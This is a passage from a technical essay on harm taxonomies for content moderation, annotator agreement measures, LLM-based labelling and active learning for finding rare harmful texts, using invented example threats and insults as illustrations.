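Suppose someone writes, "If the Lanternists open their temple on Friday, they'll get hurt," where Lanternism is an invented religion. The text threatens a religious group but doesn't otherwise insult it. A reader who applies the published definitions might label it as follows:

| Taxonomy | Labels that clearly fit | Labels that depend on the reading |
|---|---|---|
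| OpenAI, 2022 | Hate, hate with threats (H2), violence | Harassment |
| OpenAI, current | Hate, threatening hate, harassment, threatening harassment | Violence |
| Llama Guard 3 | None | Violent crimes, hate |
| Opir | Identity-based threats, direct threats | Mass violence threat |

OpenAI's current taxonomy defines violence more narrowly than its 2022 taxonomy and harassment more broadly. The current definition of violence no longer mentions threats, and a vague one such as "they'll get hurt" may not count as a depiction. The 2022 definition of harassment mentions individuals, whereas the current one covers any target. A platform that switched from the 2022 taxonomy to the current one could therefore report less violence and more harassment even if its users were writing the same things.

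Llama Guard's definitions fit this threat badly. QCRI's *LLaMA Guard 4* gives a fuller definition of violent crimes that includes hate-motivated ones, but a text must still enable, encourage or endorse the crime. Someone who announces violence arguably endorses it. The hate category requires language that demeans or dehumanises people, which this threat doesn't clearly do. If the writer added that all Lanternists are thieves, the hate category would apply. The trained model may well flag the original text anyway, but the written definitions don't make clear which category it should return.

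Opir has a specific label for identity-based threats, under the subcategory hate and discrimination. Direct threats belong to another subcategory, threats and intimidation, and threats of mass violence belong to a different top-level category. If all three labels apply to one short sentence, it gets eight labels in total, counting the categories above them.

### Few categories or many

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service and Google's ShieldGemma guard model each have four categories. A short list is easier to learn and gives each category more examples, but a longer one helps when different harms need different responses. For example, a platform may want to offer support to someone who expresses an intention to self-harm but remove a post that gives instructions for self-harm.

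More categories also mean more boundaries to define. With K categories there are K(K − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that an annotator could confuse. That is 28 pairs for eight categories, 78 for 13 and 364,231 for Opir's 854 leaves. Most of those pairs are unrelated, but no team could review them all by hand. Opir's developers had a language model write 30 unsafe prompts for each node of the tree. This supplies examples for rare categories but doesn't show that people would distinguish the categories in the same way.

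### Exclusive or overlapping categories

Markov and colleagues aimed for exclusive categories. The argument for these is that annotators label more consistently when each kind of content belongs to only one category. A single label is also simple to act on. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model from Ant Group that has more than 80 fine-grained risk types but returns only one triggered category or rule for each input.

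Dong, She and colleagues (2026) argue in *GMP*, a moderation benchmark, that real texts often don't fit a single category of harm. They give the example of a comment that uses national stereotypes to insult a politician, which contains both prejudice and a personal attack. If a benchmark accepts only prejudice as the answer, it marks a model wrong for reporting the personal attack. A platform that records only one of the harms could apply the wrong rule.

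These positions are compatible if each harm belongs to only one category but a text with two harms gets two labels. OpenAI's classifier allows more than one label per text, and Dong and colleagues mainly object to allowing only one. Distinct definitions are hard to achieve in practice, though. In OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy, for example, a single hateful threat is both H2 and V1.

In the part of the GMP dataset that tests for co-occurring harms, 793 of the 980 violating texts have at least two labels. But its creators used a language model to merge simpler fragments into texts with several violations, so this share doesn't show how often real texts contain several harms. The list of labels may raise the number further, because "insult" and "race-nationality" are separate labels and one insult about a person's nationality can count as two violations.

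### Topic, severity and target

A taxonomy that combines topic and severity in one label can rank the same kind of content differently under different topics. OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy puts threats at the most severe level of hate but at the lower level of violence, below graphic descriptions. A serious threat against a neighbour would therefore not trigger any of the three outputs for severe content. The current taxonomy fills this gap with a category for threatening harassment.

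A developer can instead record severity separately. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of images with requests and responses, uses 15 harm categories and a separate five-level scale from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. But for requests and responses, the levels come from agreement among three guard models. If all three classify a response as unsafe, it gets the highest level, even if the harm is minor.

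This scale measures certainty as much as severity, although the two are related. When annotators compared 1,000 pairs of examples from different levels, they judged the higher-level example riskier in 71% of pairs. This rate was 62% for neighbouring levels and 80% for levels further apart.

A taxonomy can also label the target of an attack separately from the type of attack. In OpenAI's current taxonomy, the target instead determines whether an attack counts as hate or harassment. Dong and colleagues list five actions, such as insult, prejudice and hate, and ten targets, such as religion, gender and profession, which give 50 combinations. An operator can then forbid insults about gender while allowing general insults, as one of their rule sets for esports chat does.

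Many of these combinations are rare. Among the 2,000 texts that Dong and colleagues use to test changing rules, 591 contain general insults and only one contains hate based on socioeconomic class. The scheme also has no action for threats, so the threat against the Lanternists would be labelled hate towards a religion, the same as a hateful remark with no threat.

### What 17 taxonomies leave out

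In their 2026 audit, Egal and Taskin examined 174 categories from 17 taxonomies, benchmarks and usage policies. They asked what each definition describes:

| What the category describes | Categories |
|---|---|
| A model's output | 104 |
| A user's intent | 25 |
| A user's own state, or an effect on the user | 15 |
| Too little information to decide | 30 |

None of the 15 categories about users themselves is for harm that another person is doing to the user. Ten concern harm from the AI system, such as emotional dependency, two concern the disclosure of personal information, two don't identify a source of harm, and one is OpenAI's category for self-harm intent.

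A child who mentions, while asking for homework help, that an adult at home hurt them therefore has no matching category. Llama Guard's definition of violent crimes includes child abuse, but as something a response must not encourage. KORA, a child-safety benchmark, has a category called "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability", but it covers chatbot responses that excuse or normalise harmful conditions at home, not what is happening to the child.

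The count of 104 output categories is less reliable than the finding about the gap. Egal and Taskin include in it all six categories from Perspective API, which scores comments written by people, and all four from ShieldGemma, whose definitions concern what a prompt contains or requests. OpenAI's definitions cover text from both users and models. Many of these categories describe what a text contains, regardless of who wrote it.

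The gap also may not exist in every taxonomy. The audit didn't include Opir, which has leaves named "trauma disclosure" and "abuse crisis". But both are in the self-harm and suicide branch, so an operator that responds the same way to everything in that branch could treat a report of abuse as a risk of self-harm.

Egal and Taskin don't recommend simply adding a detector. Flags from existing classifiers lead a system to block, filter or refuse a text, and blocking a child's report could make matters worse. Alerting a parent could be dangerous if that parent is responsible. A detector sensitive enough to catch indirect reports would also flag thousands of ordinary complaints about family life.

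They also tested six chatbots on five invented conversations. No chatbot asked the kind of open follow-up question that child-interviewing guidance recommends, but all six recognised the harm when a child explicitly described a friend being abused. The test didn't include a system that had the missing category, so it can't show whether adding the category would improve the responses.

### Whether similar categories are faulty categories

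Dong and colleagues used a different kind of audit to support their case for multiple labels. They examined SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests that puts each request in exactly one category. First they turned every request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then averaged the embeddings in each category to get a centroid and measured the cosine similarity between centroids. For two centroids *a* and *b*, this is

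cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Dong and colleagues compared SORRY-Bench with their own dataset, first using only texts with one label and then using texts with several:

| Dataset | Average similarity | Highest similarity | Most similar pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 0.1099 | 0.2892 | System intrusion and malware generation |
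| GMP, single-label texts | 0.0932 | 0.1676 | Body-shaming and disability |
| GMP, multi-label texts | 0.1309 | 0.1790 | Insult and sexual orientation |

Their conclusion that some SORRY-Bench categories are "semantically nearly indistinguishable" is stronger than the numbers support. A cosine of 0.2892 means an angle of about 73 degrees, much closer to a right angle than to zero. Typical values differ between embedding models, so the comparison with GMP is more informative than the number alone. SORRY-Bench has the highest maximum, but its average is below that of GMP's multi-label texts. It also has more chances to produce a high maximum, since its 44 categories form 946 pairs and GMP's 12 form 66.

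Dong and colleagues could reply that overlap is a problem only when an annotator must choose a single label for a text. That is a reasonable argument against single labels, but it means similarity alone doesn't identify a fault.

Centroids can also be misleading because they are averages. Suppose half the texts in category A point east and half point north, while every text in category B points north-east. Both centroids point north-east, so their similarity is 1, yet no text in A points in the same direction as any text in B.

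The opposite can happen too. Suppose 90% of A points along one axis, 90% of B points along a second, and the remaining 10% of each consists of identical texts along a third. The similarity is then

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.01

One text in ten could belong to either category, but the centroids look almost unrelated.

Even when two categories overlap, the similarity score doesn't show why. Dong and colleagues note that system intrusion and malware generation can be steps in the same attack, so the remedy is to allow both labels. They describe the second most similar pair, political belief and extremist content (0.2733), as a gradual transition, which calls for a clearer boundary. A high similarity can help a developer decide which pairs to check first. To find out whether a pair causes confusion, the developer would need to have several people label the same texts independently, then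 count how often they choose different categories.

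## What labelling studies show about category boundaries

Labelling studies test which written definitions people can apply consistently, by comparing the answers of several annotators who read the same texts.

### How a definition becomes a label

Developers often combine several annotators' answers by majority vote, and the way they count the votes can change the label. Suppose someone writes, "Nobody at the club can stand you, Sam, and all Northlanders cheat at chess." One annotator marks harassment, another marks hate and a third marks both. A separate vote on each category gives the post both labels, each by two votes to one, although only one annotator chose both. If the instructions allowed one label per text, the third annotator would have to drop one, and the post would get only the label that annotator kept.

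Annotators can disagree over whether a text is harmful or over what kind of harm it contains. For *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, two people labelled the same 500 prompts and reached different final labels on 45. They disagreed over whether the prompt was harmful in 28 cases and over its category in 17. But they only confirmed or rejected a category that someone had already proposed. The 17 may understate the disagreement over categories, because a suggested answer can sway people. A rejection also doesn't show which category the annotator would have chosen.

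Datasets treat unresolved cases differently. *MetaHarm* (2025), a collection of YouTube videos labelled by experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo, assigns a harmful video a category only if the labellers agree on one. In *AEGIS*, a safety dataset from NVIDIA, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) labelled ambiguous conversations "Needs Caution", which makes up about 13% of the labels. They then trained one version of their classifier to treat these conversations as unsafe and another to treat them as safe, so whoever deploys it can choose.

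### OpenAI's instructions and audits

Markov and colleagues used disputed cases from their calibration sessions to clarify definitions and add examples. If annotators disagreed about "Northlanders should learn some manners," for instance, the team could rule that it is a derogatory stereotype and add the sentence to the instructions.

The team also had to check whether annotators followed the instructions. Auditing a random sample would have revealed little, because nearly all the texts were harmless. Suppose an annotator and an auditor check 1,000 random texts for hateful threats:

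| | Auditor: threat | Auditor: no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator: threat | 1 | 3 |
| Annotator: no threat | 3 | 993 |

The annotator and the auditor agree on 994 of 1,000 texts, or 99.4%, but the annotator found only one of the auditor's four threats and labelled three other texts as threats that the auditor did not. Measured against the auditor's labels, the annotator's F1 is 0.25.

Markov and colleagues therefore audited each category separately, using 10 texts that annotators had labelled harmful and 10 that the model scored above 50%. The first group shows where annotators wrongly labelled text as harmful, and the second shows harmful text they missed. They then calculated F1 on these texts, treating the auditors' labels as correct.

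Suppose the auditors accept 7 of the 10 texts that annotators labelled as hateful threats. Among the 10 high-scoring texts, they find 8 threats, of which the annotators had marked 5. The annotators had marked neither of the other 2 texts. In total, the annotators correctly labelled 12 threats, with 3 false alarms and 3 misses, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80.

That recall is inflated because the first group contains only texts that the annotators marked, so it can't include any threats they missed. Among the high-scoring texts alone, the annotators found 5 of 8 threats, or 63%. The audit also can't detect threats that both the annotators and the model missed. The sample is so small that catching one more threat would raise F1 from 0.80 to 0.84. Markov and colleagues used the method to find which category annotators needed more training on, and it is better suited to that than to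 estimating the error rate of the whole dataset.

### Correcting for chance

Many studies report agreement after correcting for chance. The most common statistic for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both people had given each answer as often as they did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table above, each person marks 0.4% of texts as threats, so p_e is 0.004² + 0.996² = 0.992 and kappa is about 0.25. Krippendorff's alpha is similar and can handle more than two annotators.

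Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of texts marked as threats. In this example that estimate is only 0.008, so AC1 is 0.99. This looks nearly perfect, even though kappa looks poor for the same four counts.

When annotators for *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark, checked whether texts and images were in the right category, they agreed 92.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.17, while AC1 was 0.92. The annotators probably answered "yes" almost every time. To judge whether annotators can recognise a rare harm, readers need the counts behind the statistic, especially how many texts each annotator marked as containing it and how many both marked.

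### Searching for wrong labels

Good instructions and audits don't prevent every mistake, so Markov and colleagues periodically searched the training data for wrong labels:

1. They split the data into two halves and trained a separate model on each.
2. Each model scored the half it had not trained on.
3. They flagged every text whose label contradicted the model's prediction.
4. They audited a random portion of the flagged texts. If more than 30% of these had wrong labels, annotators labelled all the flagged texts again.

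The split matters because a model may memorise the wrong labels it trains on and reproduce them. If the search flags 1,000 texts and an audit of 100 finds 35 errors, annotators relabel all 1,000. If the audit finds 25, the rule doesn't require relabelling, although roughly 225 of the other 900 probably have wrong labels.

This method finds labels that don't fit the pattern in the rest of the data. If annotators consistently marked critical quotations of insults as hate, contrary to the instructions, both halves of the data would contain the same error. Both models would learn it, and the search would not flag it. Audits could still catch it if the auditors read the instructions correctly.

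Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, describe a similar system at Google for advertisements that are offensive next to a particular search query. They settle conflicting labels by majority vote, regularly test raters on unambiguous examples, and keep labels only from those who score well. Specialists then review likely mistakes, such as texts that an early model confidently classified differently from the raters. A test on unambiguous examples can identify careless raters, but it doesn't show how well a rater handles borderline cases.

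### Agreement by category

Early datasets with several labels per text reported agreement mainly as a single figure, which doesn't show which categories annotators disagreed on. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected an average of 3.34 annotations for each question-answer pair, across 14 harm categories. Annotators agreed 81.7% of the time on whether a pair was safe. Since about 55% of the pairs were unsafe, that corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.63. Ghosh and colleagues reported agreement of about 74%, with at least three annotations per conversation.

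Later work shows large differences between categories. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, asked 34 crowdworkers to label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. Three people read each post and could apply any number of five labels. Six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the same posts using the same definitions. The last column below shows how many of the labels chosen by a majority of people were also chosen by a majority of three models.

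| Category | Kappa between people | Kappa between models | People's labels that the models' vote matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.75 | 81% |
| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.62 | 64% |
| Sensationalism | 0.23 | 0.60 | 62% |
| Speculation | 0.21 | 0.58 | 85% |
| Satire | 0.16 | 0.53 | 49% |

Ranking the categories by raw agreement would have given a different order. People agreed on hate speech 91% of the time and on satire 92%, compared with 83% for conspiracy, largely because the first two labels were rare. The 85% for speculation is also less impressive than it looks, since individual models applied that label to 33% to 59% of posts. A model that applies a label that often will match most of the people's labels but also label many posts that people didn't.

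Agreement on rare labels is hard to measure even when the annotators are experts. For *CRADLE Bench* (2025), experts marked every kind of mental-health crisis they found in each post. Their overall Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number that either of them used, was 0.76. If one person marks hate and another marks both hate and harassment, for example, they score 0.5. But kappa was near or below zero for several rare categories, many of which appeared only once or twice. With so few examples, a low kappa can't show whether a definition is unclear.

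### Which categories people confuse

Few studies directly count which categories annotators mistake for each other. The most detailed evidence comes from *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026). Berlin and Swanda, who work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, gave people and language models the same long rules for three categories. They then counted how often three readers did not all agree on whether the user intended harm in 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark.

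| Category | Three people, per 1,000 | Three language models, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

Nonviolent crime covers offences from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, so it overlaps with many other categories. When Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases in which most people disagreed with most models, they found that annotators often chose a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, and left nonviolent crime unmarked even though its rules also applied. In effect, the annotators treated a multi-label task as a single-label one.

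The figures for the other two categories are harder to interpret. The gap between people and models on harassment is about two conversations out of 392. HarmBench has no hate speech category, so agreement on hate speech may be high only because the data contained little of it. Berlin and Swanda do name hate speech and harassment as a difficult pair, because both cover threats to individuals, and they name nonviolent crime and scams as another.

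In BeaverTails, the labels "discrimination, stereotype, injustice" and "hate speech, offensive language" tended to appear together, with a correlation of 0.41. Ji and colleagues also noted a link between violence and nonviolent unethical behaviour. But a correlation doesn't show whether annotators confused two categories or the text contained both harms.

In SalamahBench, the boundary between harmful and harmless text caused more disagreement than any boundary between two harms. Berlin and Swanda's annotators also marked political criticism of public figures and death threats with no identifiable target as harmful, contrary to the written rules. The 0 levels in OpenAI's taxonomy address this kind of mistake.

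### Disagreement as error or as information

Berlin and Swanda treat disagreement as a sign that the rules are incomplete. They write a detailed rulebook, called a constitution, for each category. The harassment constitution has over 300 lines, including decision steps, boundary notes and worked examples. When models from different companies disagree about a text, software traces the disagreement to a passage in the rules and drafts a correction for a person to approve.

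GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 24.1 of every 1,000 real chatbot conversations when given a one-paragraph definition, but in only 1.0 when given the constitution. Part of this drop may come from the constitution's narrower rules, since two models that rarely flag anything will rarely disagree. The constitution excludes fiction without a real target and hostility towards an AI, and in one sample only 16 conversations still counted as harassment.

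Other researchers see disagreement as information about how different people understand a text. As Berlin and Swanda explain, Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply one specified belief, from descriptive labelling, which records their different beliefs. Davani and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict each annotator's answer separately, and it did as well as or better than models trained on majority votes. If one annotator in ten is a Northlander and recognises an insult that the others miss, separate predictions preserve that best-informed answer, which a majority vote would discard.

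Wang and colleagues found some evidence that annotators' views affect their labels. Annotators further to the political right were more likely to mark posts as hate speech and slightly less likely to mark them as speculation. But these effects were small, and only six of the 34 annotators were conservative, so a few people's habits could have produced them. The definition of hate speech also included false statements that damage someone's reputation, so an annotator who believed an accusation against a politician would have had less reason to mark it as hate speech than one who didn't.

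Supporters of tighter rules can reply that much disagreement between labellers comes from carelessness. Before Wang and colleagues introduced stricter requirements, some workers marked every category true or every category false. A model trained to preserve all answers would have learned these as if they were real opinions. A moderator also has to make one decision about each post and be able to explain it to the person who wrote it.

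Supporters of descriptive labelling can answer that longer rules don't remove the need for judgement. Even with the constitutions, the three strongest models in Berlin and Swanda's study disagreed 191 times. In most of the cases the researchers checked by hand, each model cited a different provision of the same document. For example, one provision might count a slur towards a violation, while another exempted educational use. A person could settle such cases only with an outside assumption about how suspicious to be of the user.

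To train a classifier that enforces its policy, a platform needs prescriptive labels, which show whether a text breaks a particular rule. Descriptive labels show who finds the text harmful, which can help the platform decide what the rule should be. If a developer asks annotators for their personal opinions and then treats the majority answer as policy, the resulting labels are a poor guide both to whether a text breaks the rule and to who finds it harmful.

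### Language models as annotators

Language models now do much of this labelling, and they often agree with people. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 mini gave the same answer as human annotators on 86.4% of 7,838 texts. In 70% of the disagreements, the model labelled a text as hateful and people had labelled it as not hateful. A classifier trained on such labels would probably flag too many texts.

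Models may do better than individual experts in some settings. Kumar and colleagues tested a specially trained version of Google's Gemini on borderline advertisements. When the model and a subject expert disagreed, a panel of policy experts decided between them and sided with the model more often. However, this procedure can't detect mistakes that the model and the expert shared.

Models agree more about some types of harm than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge whether requests were safe. Every model rated fewer than 10% of requests about violence, self-harm and crime as safe. For requests involving financial and other regulated advice or automated decisions about people, the share rated safe ranged from 13% for Google's Gemma to 81% for Meta's Llama. Switching from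 Gemma to Llama would therefore have changed most of the labels in this second group.

Using several models doesn't necessarily solve this. In the election study, models agreed with each other on hate speech much more closely (a kappa of 0.62) than a vote of three models agreed with the human majority (0.43). This suggests that the models share ways of labelling posts that differ from people's. Voting can cancel out mistakes models make independently, but not mistakes they share. Wang and colleagues found that combining models from different families generally helped, while increasing the vote from three models to five slightly reduced agreement with people.

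Models can also omit secondary labels, depending on the prompt. Ma and colleagues gave Llama 3 models ten worked examples before each question, in tasks about emotions and moral values. The share of answers with several labels roughly followed the share among the examples. A prompt with mostly single-label examples could therefore teach a model to leave out harms. When a model gave two labels, the second was less accurate on average than the first. Berlin and Swanda avoided competition between labels by asking about each category separately.

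Some datasets discard the extra labels afterwards. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used several models to relabel texts whose original labels were missing, conflicting or too broad, then kept only the category with the most votes. If three models label a text as hate and one labels it as violence, it counts only as hate, even if it contains both.

A study can overlook missing labels if it checks only the ones a model assigned. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two researchers reviewed 129 labels that a language model had given to 60 Reddit posts about harm from AI. They found that 89.2% were correct, which is a measure of precision. To measure recall, they would have had to label the posts themselves and look for harms the model had missed.

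### Agreement and correctness

The rate at which two annotators disagree sets a minimum on their average error rate but no maximum. If each text has one right answer and two annotators give different ones, at least one of them is wrong, so two annotators who disagree on 26% of texts must have an average error rate of at least 13%. But annotators who agree on every text could still be wrong about all of them. If the instructions said to mark every text containing the word "kill" as violence, for example, annotators would agree almost perfectly but would wrongly mark "kill the lights".

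Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from language models lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and used the results to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses. The risk did not correlate with how closely human annotators agreed on the task, so a definition that people apply consistently may still be unreliable when a model applies it.

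A small set of human labels led to fewer false findings than a large set of model labels. When the researchers used only 100 human labels, about 10% of tests where there was no real effect gave false positives, compared with 30–40% when they combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. But small samples also make real effects easier to miss, and 100 randomly chosen texts would probably contain no example of a very rare harm.

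## Finding rare harmful texts with active learning

Active learning can find rare harms much faster than random selection, but only once the model can recognise them at least roughly. Developers therefore need to get their first examples another way.

### Starting without examples

Markov and colleagues generated their first examples of self-harm and extremely graphic violence with GPT-3, filling the gaps in prompt templates with varied details. One template for self-harm specified the narrator, the time of the event, the type of text and the writing level. It also required an unrelated word, such as "camera", and banned the phrase "self-harm". The team labelled the generated texts and used them to build the first model and to train annotators.

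Some subcategories still had very few harmful examples after several rounds of active learning. For these, the team used existing harmful texts in prompts to generate similar texts, then sent those to annotators. This improved the model noticeably.

Adding a much larger set of generated texts, twice the size of the existing training data, made the model worse. Nobody checked the labels, so a text counted as harmful if its prompt had asked for harmful text, whatever it actually said. Markov and colleagues suspect that these errors hurt the model because their existing data was already plentiful and well labelled, whereas many earlier studies that found generated data helpful had started with only a handful of labels.

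*Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a similar limit for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. In tests on spam and honesty, adding generated examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real positive examples, but adding too many made the probes worse. With one to ten real positives, training on many negatives also worked better on average than balancing the two classes.

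### How OpenAI chose texts to label

Once it had a working model, the OpenAI team repeated these steps:

1. Draw a large random sample of production traffic, mask personal information and score every text with the latest model.
2. Select texts from this sample in three parallel streams. The first picks at random, the second picks at random among texts that score above a threshold for some category, and the third picks texts whose score for a category is closest to 0.5.
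3. Combine the three selections and reweight them so that no single source dominates.
4. Have people label the result, add it to the training data and retrain.

The streams select different texts. "Northlanders are liars, and they will pay for it" might score 0.93 for hate with threats and enter through the high-scoring stream, which also includes the model's confident false positives. "Somebody should teach the Northlanders a lesson" might score 0.48 and enter through the uncertainty stream. A veiled threat such as "It would be a pity if something happened to the Northlanders' bakery" might score 0.03, so only the random stream could select it.

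The reweighting in step 3 uses metadata attached to each text. Markov and colleagues don't name the metadata, but it could be the application that a text came from. The sampling weight is proportional to the square root of the number of texts. Suppose the streams select 10,000 texts from one application and 100 from another, and the team can afford to label 550:

| | Large application | Small application |
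|---|---|---|
| Texts selected | 10,000 | 100 |
| Labelled if shares are proportional | 545 | 5 |
| Square root of the count | 100 | 10 |
| Labelled after reweighting | 500 | 50 |

The ratio between the groups falls from 100:1 to 10:1, and a text from the small application is now ten times as likely to get a label as one from the large application. Equal shares would not work, because they would require 275 texts from the small application, which has only 100. This reading treats the square root as the weight of a whole group. If it were the weight of each text, the large application would outnumber the small one by 1,000:1, which would reduce diversity when the stated aim was to increase it.

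The team also changed the mix of streams over time, as traffic shifted and as it decided which categories most needed improvement.

### Uncertainty when a text has several labels

A multi-label classifier can be sure about one category and unsure about another, so "the most uncertain text" has no single meaning. OpenAI avoided the problem by looking for scores near 0.5 in each category separately. *Minimizing Supervision in Multi-label Categorization* (2020) describes a way to combine them. It adds up each score's distance from 0.5 and selects the texts with the lowest total:

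total for text *x* = |p₁ − 0.5| + |p₂ − 0.5| + … + |p_K − 0.5|

The two approaches can disagree:

| | Hate | Harassment | Violence | Total distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Text B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Selecting by total uncertainty picks B, which is mildly uncertain in every category, while selecting by category picks A, which lies exactly on the boundary for hate. Selecting by category is safer for rare harms because it can reserve some labels for each one, whereas a single rare category has little influence on a total over 13 categories. A total also counts nested categories twice, since a text near the boundary for hate with threats is often uncertain for hate as well.

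Measures designed for single-label tasks can go wrong altogether. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) uses entropy, which it describes as perhaps the most widely used measure:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K)

This formula assumes that exactly one class is correct. If a text obviously contains both hate and harassment, a softmax gives each a score of 0.5, and the entropy is as high as it can be for two classes. Annotators would then spend time on texts that are easy to classify. Calculating a separate yes-or-no entropy for each category from its sigmoid score avoids this.

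Another measure compares the number of labels the model predicts for a text with the average number per labelled text. *Multi-Label Active Learning from Crowds* (2015) calls the difference label cardinality inconsistency. If labelled texts average 0.5 labels, a new text with three predicted labels stands out, so the measure could help find co-occurring harms. The same paper proposes asking annotators about one uncertain label at a time, because correlated labels make some answers redundant. In content moderation, this may reduce annotators' work only slightly, since they have to read the whole text anyway.

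*Harnessing the Power of Beta Scoring in Deep Active Learning* (2024) compares its own method with random selection and seven earlier active learning methods, including one that chooses the texts expected to reduce the model's loss the most. OpenAI's 2022 strategy was simpler. The team didn't use diversity sampling, which selects texts that differ from each other in content, because of the computation it required.

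### What OpenAI's experiment found

To test their strategy, Markov and colleagues began with 6,000 labelled texts from public data and ran three rounds. In each round they trained a model, scored 500,000 production texts with it, chose about 2,000 of them, labelled those, and added them to the training data. They ran the procedure twice, choosing texts by active learning in one run and at random in the other.

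| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hate with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
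| Any harm | 3.4% | 40.5% | 11.8 |

At these rates, collecting 100 hateful threats would take about 333,000 labels with random selection and 15,000 with active learning. The models improved more with active learning in every category, with performance gains of up to tenfold in rare ones.

The ratios for the rarest harms are uncertain. If the table covers the roughly 6,000 texts selected in three rounds, 0.03% is only two hateful threats, and one more or one fewer would have changed the ratio greatly. The experiment also tested all parts of the strategy together, so we can't tell how much each stream or the reweighting contributed.

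The table's figures are not enough to work out how often harms occur together. The eight percentages for active learning add up to 54.2%, more than the 40.5% of texts with any harm, but three of the eight are subcategories, whose texts should also count under the parent category. Leaving those three out doesn't solve the problem, because some harmful texts seem to have no top-level label in the table. In the random column, the five top-level categories add up to 2.8%, less than the 3.4% of texts that were not safe.

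### Simulations with abusive comments

Because OpenAI's traffic is private, other researchers simulate active learning on public datasets. They hide the existing labels and reveal a text's label only when the algorithm selects that text.

Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) did this in *Is More Data Better?* with comments by Wikipedia editors and with tweets. From each source they built pools of 20,000 texts in which 5%, 10% or 50% were abusive. They started with 20 texts chosen using keywords, then repeatedly added labels for the 50 texts closest to the decision boundary, up to a total of 2,000. The table gives results for DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model. F1 is macro-F1 over the two classes, abusive and harmless.

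| Pool | F1 with all 20,000 labels | Best F1 with up to 2,000 selected labels | Labels needed to reach 90% of the full-data F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 5% abusive | 0.807 | 0.855 | 220 |
| Wikipedia, 10% | 0.859 | 0.866 | 170 |
| Wikipedia, 50% | 0.920 | 0.920 | 170 |
| Tweets, 5% | 0.844 | 0.856 | 300 |
| Tweets, 10% | 0.904 | 0.902 | 220 |
| Tweets, 50% | 0.939 | 0.938 | 170 |

On the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse, a model trained on a tenth of the labels did better than one trained on all of them, probably because its training set was more balanced. Texts near the model's decision boundary are abusive far more often than texts in general, so selecting them brought the two classes closer to equal numbers, while the full set was 95% harmless.

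That comparison somewhat favours active learning, though. Kirk and colleagues report the highest test-set F1 that each active-learning run reached at any point, but only one result for full training. The highest score from around 40 rounds will partly reflect luck. Rebalancing the full dataset might also have closed some of the gap. Compared with random selection on the two less abusive Wikipedia pools, active learning needed 100 to 150 fewer labels to reach the 90% mark, and its F1 was 2 to 4 points higher.

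To make the datasets comparable, the researchers used binary labels, merging "abusive" and "hate speech" tweets into one class and "normal" and "spam" into the other. The results therefore show that active learning can find abuse in general, but not that it finds enough of each kind. A strategy could reach 0.855 by collecting hundreds of insults and no threats. Even 5% is about 300 times the rate of hateful threats in OpenAI's user prompts. At OpenAI's rate, a pool of 20,000 texts would contain three or four hateful threats.

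### When harmful texts are extremely rare

Selecting texts near the decision boundary can miss whole groups of harmful texts, and the problem gets worse the rarer the harm is. Suppose all the known hateful threats mention beatings. The model's boundary then forms around beatings, and each round selects more borderline texts about them. Threats to burn down a building may lie far from that boundary, where the model gives low scores and texts aren't selected for labeling. Researchers call this the missed cluster effect.

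Kazerouni, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Skewed Data Sets*, address it with an algorithm called HAL. For each label it can request, HAL takes the text nearest the boundary with probability *p*. Otherwise it explores, either by picking at random or by picking the text that is least like anything labelled so far. To measure likeness, it represents texts as points and calculates

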